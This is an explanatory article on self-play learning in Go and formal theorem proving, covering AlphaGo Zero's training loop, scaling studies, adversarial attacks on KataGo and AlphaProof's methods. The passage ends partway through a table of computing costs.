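# Mathematics and physics by self-taught AI, and the limits of brute-force search

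## What the idea is and the terms it needs

Self-taught AI systems improve at a task by practising it and keeping what works, rather than by copying human examples. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, which the London laboratory DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. AlphaGo Zero began with the rules and random moves, then played against itself for 40 days. According to Znews' *AI làm chao đảo bàn cờ vây*, it became the strongest Go player ever, human or machine.

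Mathematics, like Go, has exact rules, and an experiment can show that a guess about nature is wrong. So perhaps a program could learn mathematics or physics the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go, without a teacher, and go past what people know. How far that inference holds depends a good deal on what people gave AlphaGo Zero before its first game, and on whether a program learning a science can be given the same.

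### The argument for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) make this case at length in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led reinforcement-learning research at DeepMind and worked on its Go programs. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the 2024 Turing Award. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued, as The Tech (2026) summarises it, that systems that scale with computing power end up far ahead of those that rely on knowledge programmed in by researchers.

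Current AI learns mostly from what people have written. Silver and Sutton claim that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system, or soon will. More human data would not help much either, because it would not include theorems that nobody has proved. The system therefore needs a source of data that gets better as the system does. Silver and Sutton propose experience, which is the record of what the system tried in some environment and what happened next.

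The middle step is weaker than it looks, because human mathematicians learn from books and still prove new theorems. Learning from human work does not by itself prevent anyone from going beyond it. Imitation with nothing added would, and Silver and Sutton do limit their claim to imitation "in isolation".

Silver and Sutton make a stronger case about rewards, the scores from which a system learns. Often a person rates the system's answer before anyone has seen what it leads to. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and they argue that it limits performance because the system cannot learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards instead, which come from the consequences of an answer. A cake recipe, for instance, would be scored on how the cake tasted rather than on what a chef thought of the recipe. Go provides another example. When AlphaGo, the predecessor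 of AlphaGo Zero, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to the experts commenting. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind's engineers put the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000. A panel of human raters would probably have marked the move down, but AlphaGo won the game, so a reward based on the result would not have penalized it.

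In a thought experiment by Silver and Sutton, an AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from each stage to the next by making hypotheses and running experiments. Silver and Sutton say that a system that can't test ideas against the world in this way would be "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

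Their main evidence from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs a computer can check. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more through trial and error. This supports the claim that practice can take a system well beyond its human examples, but it leaves open whether AlphaProof could have done without them.

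Silver has since founded a company on the stronger claim. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported in January that Ineffable Intelligence, based in London, would aim at superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human. A person familiar with Silver's thinking told Kahn the goal was a system that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Silver had given his reason on a DeepMind podcast the year before, saying "We want to go beyond what humans know". The investment firm EQT, in its *Current Portfolio*, describes a learner that would acquire knowledge and skills "without relying on human data". Huang and Lin, writing for another investor, Sequoia, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. These are investors' hopes, and so far the company has funding and staff.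 It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, in the largest first funding round in Europe, and has made six senior hires, four of them from DeepMind, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*.

The opposing view is that science needs questions, meanings and measurements, and that no automatic checker supplies them. A program can establish that Black won a game or that a proof contains no gap, but it can't establish from the rules alone that a theorem is worth proving, that a letter in an equation stands for the mass of something, or what that mass is. The physicist Kyle Cranmer made the point about measurement at a 2025 panel that also included Silver. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports that Cranmer expects trial and error to work well where attempts are fast and nearly free, as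 in Go, whereas every experiment on a physical system takes time and money. The undated blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* raises the problem of meaning by asking which observations should become rewards, and which should take priority when two of them conflict.

Silver and Sutton concede parts of this. They write that earlier self-taught systems handled closed problems with one precise reward but never open-ended problems with many vague rewards, and that a new drug will still need trials "that cannot be completed overnight". Sutton goes further in a 2026 conversation with his colleague Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two hold that the world is massively more complex than any simulator, which would mean that practice inside a computer can never fully replace practice outside it. They say rewards can come from the many quantities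 that can be measured in the world, from exam results to carbon dioxide levels. Those quantities do exist, but somebody has to decide that carbon dioxide should go down before a reading of it can serve as a reward.

### Search

Both sides of this dispute use a few technical terms, most of which concern search. To search is to work through possible steps to find a sequence that reaches a goal. The branching factor is the number of choices at each step. For example, a bicycle lock with three wheels of ten digits has a branching factor of ten and 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. With *b* choices at each of *d* steps, there are *b*ᵈ sequences, so every extra step multiplies the work by *b*.

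Brute-force search tries the candidates one after another (000, 001, 002 and so on), with no learned or reasoned preference among them. A patient thief can open the lock this way, but Go has far too many possibilities to try. A player has about 250 possible moves per turn in Go and about 35 in chess, according to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* gives typical lengths of 150 moves for a game of Go and 80 for a game of chess. By the formula above, a Go game has more than 10³⁵⁹ possible courses and a chess game more than 10¹²³. The number of different board positions in Go is smaller, about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰, because many orders of play lead to the same board. All three numbers are far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is around 10⁸⁰.

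Guided search uses a trained model to decide which candidates to try first. Suppose a model picks the five most promising of the 250 moves in each Go position. Looking ten moves ahead then means examining 5¹⁰ sequences, a little under ten million, where brute force would need about 10²⁴. This helps only if the five include a good move, because a search that relies entirely on the model will miss any move the model overlooks.

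Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was only partly brute force in the strict sense, although writers often cite it as the model of brute force, as SMARTmania does. People had written its preferences in by hand, and had reasons for them. A count of the pieces left gives a rough score for any chess position, and Znews notes that Deep Blue's programmers gave it all the expertise they could collect from grandmasters. AlphaGo's preferences came from training, and SMARTmania estimates that it evaluated roughly a thousand times fewer positions than Deep Blue.

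### Learning and checking

A model that guides a search can learn which options to favour through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that earn reward become more likely. A program learning noughts and crosses, for example, fills squares at random at first. It receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and after each game a training procedure makes the program's moves slightly more likely if it won and slightly less likely if it lost. After some thousands of games, it will open in the centre more often than on an edge. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the program, so it gets stronger as the program does. Go is harder to learn from because, as Dean points out, the only reward comes at the end, and the training has to spread the credit for one win over all the moves before it.

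In his article on the new hires, Kahn defines reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward "that the person training the model establishes". The need for a person to set the reward is easy to overlook.

A language model learns in a different order. It is a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. For example, it should learn to give "nine" a high probability after "the square root of 81 is". In a second phase of training, according to Kahn, people often give the model's answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which serves as the reward. Developers can also replace these ratings with a reward from a program that checks the answers.

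Such a program is a verifier, meaning that it can check whether an answer is right without a person's help. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking the answer 83 and 97 takes one multiplication, so a pocket calculator can serve as the verifier. This task is a formal problem, one stated so exactly that a verifier can judge any proposed answer. "Find an interesting fact about 8,051" is not a formal problem. "Find the law that governs this fluid" is not one either, at least until someone has specified which measurements the law must fit and how closely.

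Proofs used to be hard to check by machine because mathematicians write them in ordinary language and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A proof assistant solves this problem by having people or programs write proofs as code, then checking each step. Lean is the most widely used proof assistant in this field. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first states that if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, there is a whole number *k* with *a* + *b* = 2*k*. The proof then gives *k* = *m* + *n*, together with the algebra that turns 2*m* + 2*n* into 2(*m* + *n*), and Lean accepts it. Lean would reject a proof that gave *k* = *m* × *n*. This check is as useful to a learning system as the score of a Go game, because it gives a definite result for every attempt and takes very little computation. The AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning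 with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes Lean as an interactive environment in which reinforcement learning can take place.

### Five places where people come in

A verifier removes people from only one part of the work, so it helps to distinguish five kinds of human input.

- Training data: the examples from which a system learns. The original AlphaGo studied 30 million positions from games between strong players, by SMARTmania's account, and AlphaProof had its hundred thousand human proofs. AlphaGo Zero had nothing of this kind.
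- Choice of problem: the decision that the system should play Go, or attack this conjecture and leave that one. Building the environment belongs here as well. Huang and Lin write that Ineffable's learner will have no human data and will learn "in a world built to teach it", and somebody has to build that world.
- Definition of success: the standard that an answer must meet. In Go it is the scoring rule, in formal mathematics the exact statement of the theorem. Silver and Sutton describe a health assistant whose user asks to get fitter and whose reward combines heart rate, sleep and steps taken; the user's request determines which signals count.
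- Checking: the application of that standard to a particular answer. A program can count the score of a Go game or run a proof through Lean. A referee who reads a proof on paper is a human checker, and so is the person who reports whether the cake was any good.
- Interpretation: what people make of an answer once they have it, including whether it is new and what it is about. Professional Go players changed their openings after studying the programs' games. When a program fits a formula to data, a physicist may recognise one of the constants as a mass.

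The third and fourth are easy to confuse. For example, a teacher defines success by writing a marking scheme, and a machine may then mark the papers.

The list above does not exactly match Silver and Sutton's division between experience and human data. They treat the person who tastes the cake as part of the environment, and her verdict as a grounded reward. On the list, her verdict is human checking, and a system that depends on it can learn no faster than people can taste and judge cakes. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", and they expect a small amount of human guidance to steer a large amount of autonomous learning.

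"Without human interaction" may mean the absence of any of the five, and writers on the subject shift between these meanings. EQT's phrase about human data rules out the first and doesn't address the rest. Znews states that AlphaGo Zero received no human data except the rules, and a few sentences later that it succeeded with no human knowledge at all. AlphaZero, the version that went on to chess and the Japanese game shogi, was given the rules of Go, though Harris writes that it taught itself the game without ever being taught them. A later program, MuZero, did start without the rules, as Kahn correctly writes, but even MuZero needed something outside itself to register who had won.

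## How self-play masters Go from the rules alone

With about 250 moves per turn and 150 turns per game, Go has too many lines of play for anyone to try them all. It also has too many positions to list each one once and mark it as won or lost. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹ arrangements, and an arrangement is legal if every connected group of stones touches at least one empty point. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, found that about 1.2% of arrangements are legal, which leaves the 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ positions already mentioned. A computer that handled a billion billion positions per second would need about 10¹⁵² seconds to go through them, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

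Tromp and Farnebäck calculated the exact number of legal Go positions, which has 171 digits, without listing them. Programmers who counted by brute force in 1994 stopped at a board of 4 by 5 points. Another week of computing would have finished the 5 by 5 board, but the 6 by 6 board would have taken over 10,000 times as long, or about two centuries. Tromp and Farnebäck instead fill the board one point at a time and group partly filled boards whose filled parts have equivalent edges, because the same completions are legal for every board in a group. Their program stores only the number of boards in each group. Even so, the full-size board took more than 250,000 hours of processor time, and the method doesn't show who wins from any position.

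The number of possible games is even larger. A 2 by 2 board has only 57 legal positions but allows 386,356,909,593 different games, because players can reach those positions in many different orders.

### One training cycle

A strong Go program therefore has to play well in positions it has never seen. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned to do this. The program plays a whole game against itself, using a neural network to evaluate each position and a search to improve on that evaluation. A training step then adjusts the network to agree better with the search and with the result of the game.

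The network receives the position *s* as 17 grids of 19 by 19 points. Eight grids mark the stones of the player to move, now and in the seven previous positions, and eight mark the opponent's. The last one shows whose turn it is. The network needs the earlier positions because the rules forbid repeating a position. It returns **p**, a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. It also returns *v*, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move, where 1 is a certain win. Both depend on θ, the network's adjustable numbers, which start out random, so at first **p** and *v* are useless.

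The search is a Monte Carlo tree search. The name comes from older programs, which judged a position by playing random games from it to the end; AlphaGo Zero uses *v* instead. The tree contains the positions examined so far, and each simulation walks down it from the current position. At every position *s* on the way, the simulation takes the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = c_puct × P(s,a) × √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

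Here N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move *a* from *s*, and Σ_b N(s,b) is the total for all moves *b* available from *s*. Q(s,a) is the average estimate for the positions those simulations reached, from the point of view of the player choosing the move. P(s,a) is the probability the network gave the move when it first evaluated *s*. U is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high P or few visits, and the constant c_puct scales it. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates the position and the search adds it to the tree. The search then adds one to N and updates Q for every move along the path.

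For example, suppose there are three possible moves, c_puct is 1, and 16 simulations have already run, so that the square root is 4.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 4 / 11 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.3 × 4 / 6 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.40 |

The network initially preferred A, but the positions after B have turned out better, so the next simulation takes B. If it ends in a bad position, with an estimate of −0.30, the average for B falls to (5 × 0.30 − 0.30) / 6 = 0.20, and its total drops to 0.38. The total for C rises to 0.41, because the square root is now √17, so the following simulation tries C. The search therefore spends most of its simulations on promising moves but still returns to the others occasionally.

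AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations and then picks a move according to the visit counts. The probability of playing *a* is

π(a|s) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s,b)^(1/τ).

The temperature, τ, controls how much chance affects the choice of move. It is 1 for the first 30 moves of a training game, so if the three moves above ended with 400, 1,000 and 200 visits, the program would play B with probability 0.625. After move 30, τ is close to zero, and the program always plays the most visited move. The program also adds random noise to P at the start of each search, so that it occasionally tries moves with a very low probability.

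The game ends when both sides pass, when one side's estimate is so low that it resigns, or after 722 moves. The program stores each position *s* with its search probabilities **π** and the result *z*, which is 1 if the player to move at *s* went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then changes θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong estimate of the result. If *v* was 0.2 and the player won, the term is 0.8² = 0.64. The second term is the sum of each search probability times the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, with the sign reversed. In the example, **π** is (0.25, 0.625, 0.125) and **p** is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which gives 1.17. The lowest possible value here is 0.90, reached when **p** equals **π**. In the third term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the adjustable numbers, and *c*, which is unrelated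 to c_puct, is 0.0001. This term keeps the numbers small, which makes it harder for the network to memorise particular games.

The search usually finds better moves than the network alone because it looks ahead. Training teaches the network to predict, without searching, the moves that took the search 1,600 simulations to find, so the next search starts from a better first guess. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. It had to win more than 55% of them to replace that network in generating training games.

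### Results and the help behind them

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A second run with a network twice as deep took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, by 89 games to 11.

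Self-teaching explains only part of the 100–0 score. Silver and colleagues tested the parts of the new network separately and found that its layer design added over 600 points of Elo rating, and that merging two networks into one added about 600 more. On the Elo scale of playing strength, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same network design and learning method but started from human games. It was 327 points weaker than AlphaGo Zero, but it also used handcrafted descriptions of the board, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the human games either.

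In a third test, the team trained a network of the same design only to copy human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network from the first run, getting 54% right against 49%, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. This supports Silver's later argument against imitation alone, though it doesn't show that human examples would hurt a system that went on to practise.

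AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including standard corner sequences, and came to prefer some corner variations that were new to professionals. It also learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, which are long forced chases across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them only much later in its training.

In DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described it as a step towards superhuman algorithms "with no human input". The paper is more exact and lists what the team built in. The program had perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate moves and score games. The network's input matched the grid of the board, and the training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. The network's design came from image recognition. An automatic procedure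 tuned the search settings, and for the 40-day run it used the network from the three-day run.

The team also had to choose a definition of winning. The scoring rules people use are not well defined if a game ends before the players have settled their borders, which often happens when a program starts out playing random moves. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a score for any final position.

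### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero, which followed later in 2017, used nearly the same method for Go, chess and shogi. It no longer relied on rotations and reflections of the board, because chess lacks those symmetries. Pawns, for example, move in only one direction. Its *v* estimated the expected result rather than the chance of winning, to allow for draws. AlphaZero also dropped the 400-game tests and updated a single network continuously.

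MuZero, from 2019, does not use the game's rules to simulate moves during its search. One part of its network turns the position into a list of internal numbers, another predicts how these numbers change after a move, and a third uses them to estimate move probabilities and the result. The search runs on these predictions instead of on real boards. MuZero matched AlphaZero in the three board games and also learned dozens of Atari video games. Its situation is closer to that of a scientist, who does not know the rules in advance. But MuZero learned its model from millions of quickly simulated games, in an environment that applied the rules and supplied the list of legal moves in the actual position.

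### Computing before the game and during it

A self-taught program can use more computing power by training for longer or by searching more before each move. The second is a form of test-time compute (computing spent on one problem after training). Even a well-trained network plays much better with search. The final AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when its network played its most probable move without searching.

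In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far extra computing during training can replace search during play. He used Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because the board's size is easy to vary and the simple rules make it easy to run many games at once on a graphics processor. An existing program, MoHex, plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so Jones could compare his networks with perfect play. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and saved 2,800 versions during training. He then had these versions play one another and rated them on a scale where perfect play is zero. On the 9 by 9 board, a program trained with ten times more computing could play equally well with about fifteen times less computing for search, until no search was left to remove. Training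 improves every later move, whereas a search must be repeated at each position, so extra training is the better use of computing for someone who wants millions of good moves, though someone who wants one very good move may prefer extra search.

Jones also found that a program with twice the computing of its opponent won about two thirds of their games. The odds are the same in a much simpler game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing, and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that strength in Hex might depend on the size of a pool of strategies that grows in proportion to computing, although for now he regards the matching odds as only a coincidence.

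In Hex, each one-cell increase in board width multiplied the training needed for perfect play by about seven. The work of enumerating every arrangement grows much faster, since going from a 9 by 9 to a 10 by 10 board adds 19 cells and so multiplies the number of arrangements by 3¹⁹, or more than a billion. Learning avoids most of this growth, at least in Hex, because what a network learns from one position helps it in many similar ones.

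How well such measurements transfer to Go is uncertain. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago. If these also held for Go, networks up to a hundred times larger could have made AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero stronger in the same training time. Neumann and Gros caution that Go has a much larger board and branching factor than the games they tested, and note that a small network is quicker at every move.

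### Why Go suits self-play, and whether it is "brute-forceable"

Go has four properties that together make this kind of learning possible.

- The rules are exact. A program can list the legal moves in any position and compute what follows from each of them.
- Simulation is almost free. AlphaGo Zero needed about 0.4 seconds for the 1,600 simulations behind a training move, and a bad move cost nothing except the game.
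- The verdict is certain. Every finished game has a winner under the scoring rule, and no amount of persuasive play can change the count.
- The opponent improves in step with the learner. A beginner who only ever meets champions loses every game and gets no hint about which moves were less bad. A copy of the program is always about equally strong, so wins and losses both occur and the results carry information.

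Chess, shogi and Hex share all four. Most scientific problems lack at least one, so a self-taught system for mathematics or physics needs a substitute for whatever is missing. A proof checker, for instance, can provide the verdict but not an opponent.

People sometimes call Go "brute-forceable" because of these results, but that is true only in a loose sense. A general method with a great deal of computing reached superhuman play without any advice on strategy, and Jones's measurements suggest that more computing reliably increases strength in such games. Go is not brute-forceable in the strict sense of trying candidates without preference. If games averaged 150 moves, the 40-day run involved about 7 × 10¹² simulations. Each simulation adds at most one new position to a tree, so AlphaGo Zero examined fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁷ of the legal positions. Its strength came from preferences that happened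 to work in positions it had never examined.

Self-play did not solve Go, in the sense of proving which side wins with best play. An exhaustive search would have covered every possible reply by the opponent, but a guided search relies on the network's estimates, which can be badly wrong in positions unlike those the network trained on.

### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed such a failure in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary began with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than itself. Its tree search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could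 run this network on any position but did not look inside it. Because a random player loses every game to KataGo, the adversary first played early, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. It claimed one corner and left a few stones scattered over the rest of the board, in territory that KataGo would easily have held. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo's territory did not count because it still contained those stones. Human players would have regarded the stones as dead, so one could object that this attack exploits the scoring rule rather than a weakness in KataGo's play. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could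 still change the result, and the adversary then lost 1,000 games out of 1,000.

They trained another adversary against the patched version, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training took, and it found a weakness unrelated to scoring. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

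| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 (unpatched) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 (unpatched) | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 (unpatched) | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move. At ten million simulations, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. More search helps, but searching enough to remove the problem would take too long to be practical.

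The adversary plays poor Go and loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Strength in Go is therefore not a simple ranking. A person can also use the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his unaided games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the ring attack to beat several other leading programs.

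The likely explanation is that the opponent that improves in step, the fourth property of Go, is a copy of the program with the same blind spots. If neither side builds towards a ring, the training games contain few rings, and the network gets little practice in judging them. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo had not reached that point after more than 15,000 GPU-days of training (days of work by a single graphics processor). Outside Go, how much these gaps matter depends on whether anyone is trying to exploit them. An opponent can steer a game towards positions that a program misjudges, but a program searching for a proof has no opponent. Its blind spots may keep it from finding a proof, but they can't invalidate one that a checker has accepted.

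KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. The original adversary gradually stopped winning, and in one test it lost all 50 games to a KataGo network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, using about half as much computing as before. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings, though slightly differently.

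In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to defend the Go program KataGo against adversarial attacks. They had KataGo practise from hand-built attack positions. They also repeatedly had an adversary look for new attacks and trained KataGo against each one. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but each failed against new adversaries trained to beat it. Go should be a favourable case for a defender, since the programs play far above human level and an attacker can only make legal moves.

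Finding weaknesses in game-playing programs may become easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a program goes wrong and does not need to train an adversary first. A defender could use it to collect practice positions, but Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that a program trained on its known failures would still have others.

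## Proving theorems as a game against a proof checker

A program can build a Lean proof one move at a time, much as it plays Go. The position is a list of goals, which are the statements the program still has to prove, each with the assumptions it may use. A move is a tactic, a short command that either proves a goal or replaces it with others that ought to be easier. The program wins when no goals remain and the kernel, the small part of Lean that performs the final logical check, accepts the proof. As Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research*, nobody has to trust the tactics, because the kernel checks whatever proof they produce.

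*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) proves a small theorem: if a natural number *n* is greater than 0, then *n* is less than 2*n*. The table lists the moves of the proof and the goals left after each one.

| Move | Goals left to prove |
|---|---|
| (start) | `n > 0 → n < 2 * n` |
| `intro h` | `n < 2 * n`, assuming `h : n > 0` |
| `cases n` | `0 < 2 * 0`, assuming `h : 0 > 0`; and `n' + 1 < 2 * (n' + 1)` |
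| `apply h` | `n' + 1 < 2 * (n' + 1)` |
| `apply Nat.le_trans` | `n' + 2 ≤ ?m`; and `?m ≤ 2 * (n' + 1)` |
| `exact n' + 2` | `n' + 2 ≤ n' + 2`; and `n' + 2 ≤ 2 * (n' + 1)` |
| `rfl` | `n' + 2 ≤ 2 * (n' + 1)` |
| `rw [two_mul, add_succ]` | `n' + 2 ≤ (n' + 1) + (n' + 1)` |
| `have h1 : 1 ≤ n' + 1` | `1 ≤ n' + 1`; and the previous goal, now assuming `h1` |
| `apply Nat.succ_le_succ (Nat.zero_le _)` | `n' + 2 ≤ (n' + 1) + (n' + 1)`, assuming `h1` |
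| `exact Nat.add_le_add_left h1 (n' + 1)` | none |

The first move, `intro h`, turns the condition *n* > 0 into an assumption named h. Then `cases n` splits the proof in two, since *n* is either 0 or one more than some number *n′*. When *n* is 0, the assumption and the goal both reduce to 0 < 0, so the assumption proves the goal even though both are false. When *n* is *n′* + 1, the proof uses an intermediate number, which Lean writes as ?m until a later move gives it a value. Setting it to *n′* + 2 makes one half of the goal obvious and leaves a little arithmetic for the other.

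Kripner and Straka learned the importance of using the kernel to determine whether a proof wins from NanoProof, their theorem prover modelled on AlphaProof. The tool connecting it to Lean originally skipped the kernel's check on individual moves, and it accepted 12 incorrect proofs that NanoProof found. Lean itself rejects at least one of them because part of the proof is missing. Kripner and Straka now run the kernel's check on whatever each move adds and have Lean verify every finished proof separately.

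### How the game differs from Go

A Go network can give a probability to each of 362 moves. Lean's moves are pieces of text that can contain any formula, so there is no complete list of them. In the example, the program could have set ?m to anything. With *n′* + 1, the goal *n′* + 2 ≤ ?m would have been false, and with *n′* + 5, the goal ?m ≤ 2(*n′* + 1) would have failed for *n′* = 0, 1 and 2. The network therefore writes tactics the way a language model writes text, and the search considers only what the network has written. NanoProof writes six tactics at a time, and Lean runs them immediately and throws out any that cause errors. Both NanoProof and AlphaProof can also write more tactics for a position they have already explored, in case none of the earlier ones was good.

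Many legal moves make no progress, as when one tactic swaps the two terms of a sum and the next swaps them back. In a typical run of NanoProof, 18% of valid tactics led to a goal that the program had already reached on the same path. It once used about thirty tactics to prove that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i), when three were enough. Kripner and Straka remove such unnecessary steps before the network learns from a proof.

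The lack of an opponent makes searching simpler. A Go program must commit to a move and wait for the reply, whereas a prover can keep extending a single tree until it contains a complete proof. But training becomes harder, because a theorem's difficulty is fixed, while an opponent in self-play improves with the learner. The designers therefore need many problems of varied difficulty and a rule for choosing among them. NanoProof gives each theorem a few attempts, then picks it less often if the program has proved it several times in a row or has never proved it.

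In both Go and theorem proving, the reward comes only at the end, but even random play in Go produces a winner, while random tactics almost never produce a proof. A prover that started with no training would fail to prove nearly every theorem and have very little to learn from. Kripner and Straka note that even writing valid and varied tactics is hard, so they train the network on human proofs before it starts to practise.

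The last difference is that a tactic such as `cases` can split a goal into several. The program has to prove all of them, but it needs only one working tactic for each. Computer scientists call the resulting search tree an AND-OR tree. NanoProof scores a proof by the length of its longest branch, and shorter is better. Suppose the network estimates that tactic A will leave two goals, which need 2 and 7 further moves, and that tactic B will leave one goal, which needs 5. Tactic A then counts as 8 moves and tactic B as 6, so B ranks higher. AlphaProof also judges a split by its hardest part, according to *AlphaProof Paper* (domrigby, 2025), a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, who helped build the system. The search can work on the parts in any order, unless they share an unknown such as ?m.

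### How AlphaProof learned

DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. The system combines a network that writes tactics with AlphaZero's search and training loop. According to domrigby, the network learned first from mathematics and code, rather than the web at large, and then from 200,000 proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Silver and Sutton give the number of human proofs as 100,000.

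Practice requires problems more than solutions, and few problems existed in Lean. DeepMind further trained Gemini, its general-purpose language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that this autoformalization produced 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each original problem. A translation can change a problem's meaning, which is serious when someone wants to know whether a particular theorem is true. It matters less in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement to practise on. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it can earn a reward even when a statement is false.

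The main training then followed the same cycle as in Go. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each statement, Lean checked the result, and the network learned from every success. The searches were short at first and could solve only easy problems. domrigby writes that DeepMind lengthened them gradually to avoid wasting time on impossible problems.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, in which it trains further on a problem after receiving it. It generates millions of variants of the problem, tries to prove or disprove them, and learns from its successes until it can solve the original. Rute (2024), relaying an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, gives examples such as the same statement for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. The program gets no reward from a hard problem until it solves it, so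 it cannot learn from that problem alone. Some of the variants are easier, and practising on them improves the network on the kind of tactic the original needs. This training changes the network itself, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network stays the same when it searches for longer before a move.

All this takes a great deal of computing. Kripner and Straka collect the reported figures in TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

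| Stage | TPU-days |
|---|---|
| Initial training of the network | 10 |
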